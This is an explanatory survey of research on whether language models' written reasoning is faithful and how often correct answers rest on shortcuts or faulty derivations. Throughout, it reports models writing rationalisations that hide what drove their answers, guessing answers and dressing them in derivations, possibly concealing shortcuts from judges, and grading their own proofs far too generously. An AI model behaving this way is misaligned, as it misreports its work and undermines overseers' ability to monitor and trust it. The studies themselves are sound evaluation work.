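Mang and colleagues consider memorisation a likely contributor, but their examples suggest that clues in the problem matter too. One problem, whose answer is 468, is about a triangle inscribed in a circle of radius 13. Of the 13 candidate answers they print, 12 are multiples of 13. Recall of 468 alone would not explain why the model also proposed 312, 338 and 390. It seems more likely that the model inferred that the answer has a factor of 13 without determining the rest.

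The gap between 83% and 63% is only a correlation. Problems with an unexplained jump may differ in other ways. For example, their answers may be easier to narrow down, which could produce both the jump and the higher rate. The classification contains only 21 such jumps, so the gap may amount to about four cases. Nobody checked whether the problems were in the training data.

A better test would use problems written after the model's training, or have the model answer without written reasoning and then change the input. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes the second approach. The researchers select school problems that a model can answer with its reasoning left empty, and then change one number. If the model repeats the old answer, it was probably relying on memory. If the answer changes correctly, the model must have calculated something without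 writing it down.

Current models can do some calculations without writing out the steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), GPT-5.5 multiplied four-digit numbers with 98.5% accuracy and no written working. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, far too many for it to have memorised the products. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that GPT-5.5's limit without written reasoning is tasks that take a person about three minutes, which it completes 50% of the time.

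*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on what happens inside models, describes how a model can find an intermediate fact in its early layers and use it in later ones. It also describes shortcuts, in which the model links the question directly to the answer without representing the intermediate fact. A correct direct answer could come from either process.

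A physicist can solve the falling-stone problem in a few seconds, so a current model can almost certainly solve it before writing a word. This makes response E realistic.

### Testing whether the reasoning is faithful

A model that can answer without a derivation may still rely on one, just as someone who knows that 12 × 12 is 144 can still work it out on paper and rely on the result. Researchers use the tests in this table to find out whether a model's written reasoning leads to its answer.

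| Test | With the falling stone | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | Stop after h = ½gt² and demand the answer | The model may have a second route that it uses only when the first is blocked |
| Corrupt the reasoning | Change the first line to h = gt² and let the model continue | The edited text may be unlike anything the model would write |
| Plant a hint | Add "a colleague got 3 s" and see whether the response mentions it | It covers only this one influence |
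| Read the internal activity | Predict the answer before the first line | A predictable answer may still be open to change |
| Steer the internal activity | Push it towards another answer | The push may act on the final answer directly |

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes cutting the reasoning, which tests whether the model needs it, from corrupting the reasoning, which tests whether wrong reasoning constrains what comes next. If the model continues from the planted mistake h = gt² to √2 ≈ 1.41 s, it is following the text. If it still answers 2 s, it fails this test of faithfulness, even though it gives the user the right number.

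Sometimes the written reasoning already conflicts with the answer, so no experiment is needed. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls one form of this "silent error correction". In its example, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 but later uses the correct value, 13, when adding the sides. Response C does the same with its missing ½, so the step from its first line to its second can't be how the model got the formula.

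If the reasoning is a program, the evaluator can run it. Ran and colleagues re-examined a response from an older benchmark in which a model reported that its code had returned 3.87 for the rate at which water soaks into soil. The formula in the code was reversed, and running it would have given about 4.63. The response had received full credit because 3.87 was the right answer.

According to Barez and colleagues, when researchers put a hint containing an answer into the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. One model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer is 4. It wrote a derivation with an intermediate value of 0.8, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to choose that value.

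These rates depend on the set-up. In another study that Barez and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time. They also note other researchers' warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. A model that mentions every hint may still leave out other influences, so a high rate doesn't establish that the rest of its reasoning is faithful.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning that a model writes after being given the answer. This is the kind of reasoning in response E, but produced on purpose. Developers use it as training data when they have answers but no derivations. For each token, Peng and colleagues measured how uncertain the model was about what to write next, both with and without the answer. A bigger difference meant that the answer influenced the text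 more.

They also told the model not to reveal the answer until the end. The reasoning then shared fewer words with the answer but depended on it more at each step. Someone who looked only for traces of the answer in the text would have wrongly concluded that the reasoning depended on it less.

### Answers that exist before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer inside the model before the reasoning began. They used five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and four kinds of question with two possible answers:

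- whether a statement about history contains an anachronism;
- whether a conclusion follows from given premises;
- whether a social action is acceptable;
- whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

A model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers. Cox and colleagues recorded this list at the last token before the reasoning. They averaged the lists for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for those it answered "no". The difference is a direction in the space of internal states. They then measured how closely the model's state pointed in that direction on 500 new questions per task.

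They report the results as an AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" question. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect predictor would give 1. The table averages their figures over the five models and also shows how much written reasoning improved accuracy.

| Task | AUC before any reasoning | Accuracy gained from reasoning |
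|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 points |
| Social actions | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Sport | 0.910 | 9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 9.7 points |

For questions about anachronisms and social actions, the answer was almost completely predictable before the model had written anything, and reasoning hardly improved accuracy. Cox and colleagues conclude that prediction works worse where reasoning is more useful. Logical deduction fits this pattern well, but on sports questions reasoning helped about as much as it did on logical deduction, and the answer was still highly predictable. A model can apparently lean strongly towards an answer and still correct some of its mistakes while reasoning.

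In the cutting test, the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, and the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. In the corrupting test, they replaced it with misleading reasoning about anachronisms, and every model changed its answer more than half the time. These models didn't need their reasoning to get the answer, but they followed it when it was wrong, so "pre-committed", Cox and colleagues' term for such answers, is a little strong.

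To test whether the direction influences the answer, they added multiples of it to the model's internal state while it wrote. This often reversed the answer, and more often than equally large pushes in random directions did. The reversal rate for random pushes levelled off at around 50%, as expected if they made the model guess. Some of the steered models produced a false premise to fit the new answer, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". Others stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow.

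The researchers kept intervening on the model until the last token, so part of the effect may come from biasing the final word directly. In the one model they tested that was trained to reason at length, they could still predict the answer to some extent but had little success in changing it, so the results may not apply to the models people now use for science.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, asked a related question about five open models and four sets of problems, including school mathematics. They had each model answer once directly and once after writing out its reasoning, and kept the cases in which the two answers agreed. A tool called a sparse autoencoder split the model's internal state into thousands of separate features, which they treat as concepts. They then deleted the concepts that were active in both runs and measured the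 fall in the probability of the answer ŷ,

Δp = P(ŷ | r) − P(ŷ | r′),

where r is the internal state behind the direct answer and r′ is the same state without the shared concepts.

Deleting the shared concepts lowered the probability far more than deleting the same number of other concepts. But the amount of overlap between the two runs barely predicted the size of the effect. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median effect 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Seeing the same concepts active in both runs is therefore very weak evidence that the reasoning was faithful.

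Even a large Δp would probably not help detect response E, because the concepts "2" and "seconds" may well be active in both runs, and deleting them would make the answer less likely whether or not the model had used its derivation.

### Is written reasoning an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that an explanation of a model's answer has to identify what caused it, and that written reasoning alone doesn't do this. In experiments, researchers have repeatedly found causes that the written reasoning omits. For instance, when asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined a stored estimate for numbers of about that size with a separate calculation. When asked how it had found the sum, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

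One analysis of 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought argues that researchers too readily treat a model's written reasoning as an account of what it computes. It found that 21.7% of the papers did this, including 14 of the 35 on medicine.

The natural reply is that a sound derivation, like response E's, justifies its result no matter who or what found it. Adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and adding the tens proves that 36 + 59 = 95, even if the model reached 95 another way. Mathematicians often find a theorem by intuition and construct the proof afterwards, and nobody rejects the proof for that reason.

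Both arguments are right because they concern different questions. Barez and colleagues ask why the model wrote 95, and the reply is about why anyone should believe that the sum is 95. Barez and colleagues nearly mix the two questions when they include soundness among their four criteria for a faithful explanation, though they concede that a model can reason incorrectly and report that reasoning accurately. Response B may be a faithful record of a bad method.

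The reply depends on someone checking the derivation. A reader who can't follow a forty-page calculation, and trusts it because the model seems to reason carefully, is relying on the process that produced it. That is risky because the steered models could produce a coherent argument for a conclusion that the researchers had pushed them into. A reader who checks the premises will notice that Messi is not a basketball player, but most readers would find a false premise in quantum field theory much harder to spot.

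There is also evidence that written reasoning is more faithful when the model can't solve the problem without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises this research, along with findings that a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. The evidence on faithfulness is somewhat reassuring for long calculations, which the model has to write out, but it will apply to fewer problems over time. Redwood Research estimates that the length of task a model can do without written reasoning doubles about every 373 days, with a wide uncertainty range of 167 to 691 days.

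### Which uses need faithful reasoning

| Use | Sound derivation | Faithful reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a result that nobody can check independently | needed | not needed |
| Reusing the formula for another height or planet | needed | not needed |
| Teaching someone why the result holds | needed | not needed |
| Finding out why a model makes a certain mistake | not needed | needed |
| Detecting that a model used a leaked answer | not needed | needed |
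| Monitoring a model for concealed aims | not needed | needed |

The uses in the upper half concern the stone, and those in the lower half concern the model. An unsound derivation can be more useful than a sound one for the uses in the lower half. If response B is faithful, a developer can see from it exactly what to fix, but can learn nothing from response E, even though it reads perfectly.

An evaluator can often predict whether a model will solve the next problem by testing it on similar ones, without knowing whether its stated reasoning is faithful. Someone who wants to use a model for a thousand falling-stone problems can try it on fifty heights, a few values of g and some falls long enough for air resistance to matter. If the answers are right, the model probably has a rule that works in that range, whether its derivations look like A's, C's or E's.

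## How often correct answers rest on faulty reasoning

Responses B and C to the falling-stone problem are invented, so they show that a correct answer can rest on faulty reasoning but not how often it does. In published evaluations of real models, the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning ranges from about 7% to more than 90%. The range is this wide mainly because evaluators used different problems and different standards for what is faulty.

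### Eleven models and 3,528 solutions

In August 2026, Ren and colleagues published one of the largest counts of correct answers with faulty reasoning. They collected 3,528 solutions from eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They prompted the models to reason step by step and did not mention shortcuts.

Three judge models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2) then voted on whether each solution was a hack, meaning that it replaced the step the problem is meant to test with a shortcut that does not establish the answer. The judges saw only the problem and the solution. A separate check compared the final answer with the reference answer. The study combines the two verdicts in three measures.

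- **Accuracy** is the share of solutions with a correct final answer.
- **The hack rate among correct answers** is the share of those answers that the panel flagged.
- **Derivation-adjusted accuracy** is the share of all solutions that have a correct answer and no flag.

The third follows from the other two:

derivation-adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − hack rate among correct answers).

For GPT-5.5 this gives 48.1% × (1 − 0.210) = 38.0%. Out of 1,000 solutions, 481 would have the right answer. The panel would flag 101 of them, leaving 380.

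| Model | Accuracy | Hack rate, all solutions | Hack rate, correct answers | Derivation-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 22.0% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 12.3% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 22.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.7% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 14.1% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 20.9% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
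| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 20.5% | 19.5% | 30.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 38.2% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 35.7% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 50.3% | 28.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 60.4% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

The adjustment changes the ranking. GPT-5.5 has the most correct answers, but Kimi K3 has the most that are also free of flags.

For nine of the eleven models, the hack rate among correct answers ranges from 8.2% to 23.9%, with no clear relation to accuracy. Ren and colleagues report that the rate grows steeply as models get weaker, but that pattern comes mostly from the last two rows of the table. GPT-4.1, which the study included as a deliberately weak reference, has a rate of 44.1%, which appears to be 15 of only 34 correct answers. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 61%.

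The rate over all solutions is easy to misread because it includes flagged solutions with wrong answers. It rose from 20.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 38.2% for Opus 4.8, but the rate among correct answers rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Most of the extra shortcuts led to wrong answers and so earned no credit. Stronger models' shortcuts also reach the right answer more often. About 43% of the solutions that the panel flagged for Opus 4.7 had the right answer, compared with 7% for GPT-4.1.

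### Difficulty, subject and version

The study also includes 603 solutions to easy problems, mostly from textbooks. The harder problems come from competitions and from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts. The table shows hack rates over all solutions, right or wrong.

| | Easy | Competition | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.5% | 38.3% | 41.3% |
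| Physics | 2.0% | 15.9% | 26.9% |
| Chemistry | 3.9% | 32.5% | 39.4% |
| All subjects | 2.2% | 28.3% | 37.4% |
| All subjects, strongest models only | 2.2% | 16.1% | 26.3% |

Shortcuts still become more common on harder problems when only strong models are counted, as in the last row. That row gives the fairest comparison because only strong models solved the easy problems. The row above also includes weak models in its rates for the harder problems. Ren and colleagues attribute those rates to the same eleven models as before, but that can't be quite right. Those models average about 36% in mathematics, below both 38.3% and 41.3%, so the pool seems to contain more solutions from weak models than the main table does.

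Physics has the lowest rates on the harder problems. Shortcuts there seldom produce a correct answer, since a guessed formula is usually wrong. In a later run with the three judge models as solvers, only 5.2% of their correct physics answers were hacks.

Newer versions of a model mostly take fewer shortcuts. The shortcut rate over all solutions fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate for Claude Opus fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8.

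Each family's versions were all scored by the same judge from outside the family, so these trends are fair within a family. The levels can't be compared between families, because some judges are much stricter than others. On the same 300 solutions, GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 25.8%. Part of each decline may also occur because a model that can solve more problems properly has fewer left to guess on.

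### Does the form of the answer matter?

The rates also vary between benchmarks, from 16% on PHYBench, a set of physics problems, to 42% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues doubt that difficulty alone explains the rates, because they describe PHYBench as one of the hardest benchmarks. They suggest that the form of the answer matters. The answers in PHYBench are formulas. A model can try whole numbers until one fits, but it can't easily search through all possible formulas.

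The explanation is plausible, but PHYBench may be easier than it looked. Ansari and colleagues had physicists review 56 PHYBench problems that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed. The grader had rejected a correct answer in 40 cases, the problem or reference answer was faulty in 13, and the model had made a real mistake in only three. After corrections, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 46.5% to 89.9%. Models may therefore take few shortcuts on PHYBench because they can solve its problems. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by asking for the same result once as a formula and once as a number.

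The physicists also found faults in 86 of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Wrong reference answers lower derivation-adjusted accuracy too, so this measure understates what a model can derive on such questions. The experts in the solution-hacking study noticed defects in only about 3% of the problems they saw, but their main task was to judge solutions.

### Testing the panel against experts

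To test the panel, Ren and colleagues had experts with PhDs in the relevant subject label 300 solutions as hacks or clean. The experts didn't know which model had written a solution or how the panel judged it. The table covers the 293 solutions with usable labels.

| | Expert: hack | Expert: clean |
|---|---|---|
| Panel flagged it | 63 | 32 |
| Panel passed it | 40 | 158 |

The panel agreed with the experts on 221 of the 293 (75.4%). A panel that never flagged anything would have agreed on 64.8%. About a third of the flags were wrong (32 of 95), and the panel missed 39% of the hacks (40 of 103).

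Since the misses outnumber the false flags, Ren and colleagues conclude that all their hack rates are lower bounds. But the balance between the two errors depends on how many hacks there are to miss. Suppose the true hack rate is t and the panel keeps making errors at the same rates. It then flags 61% of the hacks and 17% of the clean solutions, which comes to

0.61t + 0.17(1 − t).

The panel reports 39% when half of all solutions are hacks, which is too low, and 21% when only 10% are, which is more than twice the true rate. The errors balance when about 30% of solutions are hacks, and below that the panel overcounts. On this calculation, every rate among correct answers in the table of models is too high except the one for GPT-4.1.

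However, the panel's error rates can't be the same everywhere. A panel that flags 17% of clean solutions would flag about 17% of a large set even if it contained no hacks. On the easy problems, the panel flagged only 13 of 603 solutions (about 2%), so it evidently makes far fewer false flags there. It may make fewer on some of the harder problems too.

The study's sampling is another reason to distrust the calculation. To get enough hacks for a useful test, Ren and colleagues selected 107 solutions that an earlier version of the judge had flagged and 193 that it had passed, a higher share of flagged solutions than in the main collection. If one judge wrongly flags a clean solution, others probably will too, so false flags should be less common in the main collection than in this sample.

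The study includes a correction for this selection. In physics, for example, the earlier judge had flagged about 13% of the solutions. The experts confirmed 53.6% of its flags and found a hack in 16.7% of the solutions it had passed. The corrected rate is

0.536 × 13% + 0.167 × 87% ≈ 22%.

The correction also raises the rate from 31% to about 37% in mathematics and from 21% to about 38% in chemistry. These increases are better evidence of an undercount than the raw number of misses, but they have weaknesses too. Two thirds of the corrected physics rate comes from solutions that the judge passed and a single expert rejected. No second expert labelled any solution, so nobody knows how many of these solutions another expert would also reject. In chemistry, the earlier judge agreed with the experts barely more often than chance.

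The correction covers only the three models that wrote the 300 solutions. These models are also the three judges, and no judge votes on its own model's work. The panel therefore flags a solution by one of them only if both other judges agree, but it needs just two votes out of three to flag a solution by any of the remaining eight models, so it flags those more readily. When Ren and colleagues let each judge vote on its own model's work and applied the two-out-of-three rule to the 300 solutions, agreement with the experts rose from 75.4% to 77.7%. But the experts labelled no solutions by the other eight models, so the panel's error rates on those are unknown. The easier rule also puts the eight at a disadvantage, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of 8.2% may be low partly because of the stricter rule.

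Hack detection counts some justified answers, such as the six primes, and even a perfect detector would miss ordinary mistakes that don't change the result. Ren and colleagues also ran a checker for incorrect steps, which flagged 53% of 117 shortcut-free solutions with correct answers. Some of those flags were surely mistaken, and others concerned small slips, but response C would belong among the flagged solutions.

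The study therefore gives good evidence that shortcuts are common on hard problems and rare on easy ones. It doesn't give a reliable lower bound for any particular model, and a difference of a few points between two models may come from the judges.

### What happens when shortcuts are forbidden

Under the standard prompt, a model gains nothing by reporting that it can't solve a problem, so it may as well guess. One model wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before it proposed an answer and checked it. Ren and colleagues suspect that training on final answers encourages this guessing, though they haven't tested the idea.

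They did test whether instructions can discourage it. The three judge models solved the hard problems again with four different additions to the prompt.

- The ban-list forbids five named shortcuts, such as numerical search.
- The necessity rule gives no credit unless the reasoning proves that the answer must be right.
- The guardrail has a similar rule but permits an exhaustive search if that is the intended method.
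- The pre-commit rule makes the model name its method first and then mark each key step as derived or guessed.

All four let the model decline to answer. The third column shows the difference between accuracy and derivation-adjusted accuracy.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Correct but hacked | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5% | 6.8% | 34.7% | 0.0% |
| Guardrail | 39.8% | 4.7% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
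| Ban-list | 38.3% | 3.5% | 34.8% | 13.2% |
| Necessity | 37.6% | 3.5% | 34.1% | 16.5% |
| Pre-commit | 33.3% | 2.0% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

Ren and colleagues argue that the lost accuracy never reflected real ability. If the models could have derived the answers they had guessed, they would have done so once guessing was forbidden, and derivation-adjusted accuracy would have risen. Instead, the models mostly declined to answer. The ban-list results fit this reading well, since the prompt halved the credited hacks and left derivation-adjusted accuracy unchanged.

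Results from the strictest prompt, the pre-commit rule, support a competing interpretation that such instructions also suppress honest solutions. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points under this rule, with 4.8 points coming from credited hacks and 3.4 from unflagged answers. Unflagged answers accounted for 5.8 of the 6.9 points lost in physics but only 1.2 of the 8.8 lost in mathematics, so the argument by Ren and colleagues is much stronger in mathematics.

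Most of the loss in derivation-adjusted accuracy under the pre-commit rule came from Claude Opus 4.7, which dropped from 41.2% to 33.0%, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each lost about one point. With the ban-list, Opus 4.7 improved to 44.3%, so it could derive more than it did under the standard prompt. The pre-commit rule's demand to certify every key step apparently made it give up on problems it could solve. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that an overly strict prompt can have this effect.

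Forbidding shortcuts can help on easier problems. With the necessity rule, derivation-adjusted accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the models must have guessed some answers that they were able to derive.

A model might also respond to the new instructions by hiding its shortcuts. The instructions describe much the same features that the judges look for, because Ren and colleagues developed both from the same expert labels. A model could therefore lower its hack rate without reasoning any better, by guessing a formula and then writing a plausible derivation around it. Experts would have to read some of the new solutions to find out how often this happens.

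### Thirty-two questions chosen to catch shortcuts

Other evaluators have found both lower and higher rates. Mang and colleagues tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 mathematics questions. They chose questions that the small model they had trained on final answers got right at least once in 32 attempts, but never by sound reasoning.

| Model | Unsound among correct answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
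| GPT-5 | 4 of 29 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 27 | 30% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 11 of 26 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 12 of 25 | 48% |

These rates can't be applied to mathematics problems in general, because every question had already produced a right answer for a wrong reason. The samples are also small. With only 29 correct answers, GPT-5's true rate on questions like these could be anywhere from about 5% to 31%. Still, the results show that much stronger models can make the same mistakes as a small one.

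### Inequalities with guessable answers

Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, found the highest rates of correct answers with faulty reasoning. Their benchmark, IneqMath, has 200 new olympiad-level problems written by International Mathematical Olympiad medallists. The task in each is to find either the best constant in an inequality or the relation between two expressions, so a program can check the answer even though the difficulty lies in the proof.

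In one of the practice problems, the task is to find the largest C for which

√(a² + (1−b)²) + √(b² + (1−c)²) + √(c² + (1−a)²) ≥ C

for all real numbers a, b and c. A model could try a = b = c = ½, which makes each root equal to √½ and the sum equal to 3√2/2, or about 2.12. This is the correct answer. But a single example only shows that C can't be larger than 2.12. To prove that the sum never falls below this value, the model has to cover all other choices of a, b and c.

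One judge model checks the final answer, and four others look for conclusions drawn from a few examples, logical gaps, unjustified rounding and arithmetic errors. A solution counts as fully correct only if it passes all five. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Correct answer | Fully correct | Correct answers that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 92% |
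| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 76% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 43% |

Answer-only grading would rank Grok 3 mini far above o3, although o3 produced more than three times as many fully correct solutions.

Logical gaps were by far the most common fault, affecting 85% of all solutions on average. The judges for gaps, examples and rounding matched human labels on 91% to 96% of the solutions used to test them, but the arithmetic judge matched on only 71%. That judge probably had little effect on the totals, because it flagged fewer than 7% of solutions. Still, a sound solution fails if any judge wrongly flags it, so the judges' false flags add up.

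Some of the results also depend on how much the models could write. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct answer to only 7% of the problems, and 6% were fully correct. Only one in seven of its correct answers had faulty reasoning, but that share is based on very few answers. When allowed to write more, it got 43% fully correct on a sample of 40 problems.

### Proofs at the 2025 olympiads

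Lucky answers are less likely to earn points in a competition that requires proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, starting within hours of the problems' release. Two experts graded each solution out of 7 points. The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 of 42 points, and seven models averaged 2 or less.

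In Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini both scored 85% on a combination of short-answer competitions. At the olympiad, they earned 25% and 19% of the points. Good short-answer scores were thus a poor predictor of the ability to write proofs, although the olympiad's harder problems account for part of the gap. Because the olympiad scores are for proofs, they don't measure what share of correct answers had faulty reasoning.

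The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. When Petrov and colleagues had models grade the solutions using a marking scheme and a correct solution, most gave far too many points. The experts gave o3-mini 0.9 points in total, while o3-mini gave itself 19.5.

Training on short answers seems to have affected some of the proofs. One problem asked for all positive integers k that make a certain expression a whole number for every n. The model QwQ correctly found that every even k works, but then boxed 2 as its final answer, as if the problem required a single number.

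These results were out of date within months. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where, according to Scientific American, each problem requires a written argument several pages long rather than a brief numerical answer. A table in Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* shows that AI solved the first five of the six problems but didn't find the right answer to the sixth.

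### Why the counts differ

The table compares these counts with three from earlier sections. It leaves out the USA olympiad, which has no rate among correct answers.

| Study | Problems | What counted as faulty | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues (2022) | School word problems | A faulty step | 11% to 20% |
| Guo and colleagues (2025) | Competition mathematics | Any gap or unjustified step | 50% |
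| Mang and colleagues (2025) | 32 questions chosen to catch shortcuts | Unsound reasoning | 14% to 48% |
| Sheng and colleagues (2025) | Olympiad inequalities | Failing any of four judges | 43% to 92% for the four models above |
| Ren and colleagues (2026) | Competitions and Humanity's Last Exam | A shortcut at an essential step | 8% to 44% |
| Liu and colleagues (2026) | Quantum field theory | Final answer doesn't follow from the derivation | 7% on average |

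The rate depends at least as much on the problems and the standard for judging the reasoning as on the model. For o4-mini, it was 48% on the 32 questions and 76% on the inequalities. Rates are high when the standard requires complete proofs, especially if the answer is easy to guess. The field theory study has the lowest average partly because its judge applied the narrowest standard.

The fall from 50% in 2025 to 7% in 2026 is therefore not a reliable measure of progress. Comparisons between versions of the same model are better evidence, and they mostly show newer versions taking fewer shortcuts, although Claude Opus 4.8 took more than its predecessor. In the field theory study, several of the strongest current models had almost no unsupported answers. On Ren and colleagues' harder and more varied problems, the panel still flagged 21% of the correct answers from GPT-5.5 and 11% of those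 from Kimi K3.
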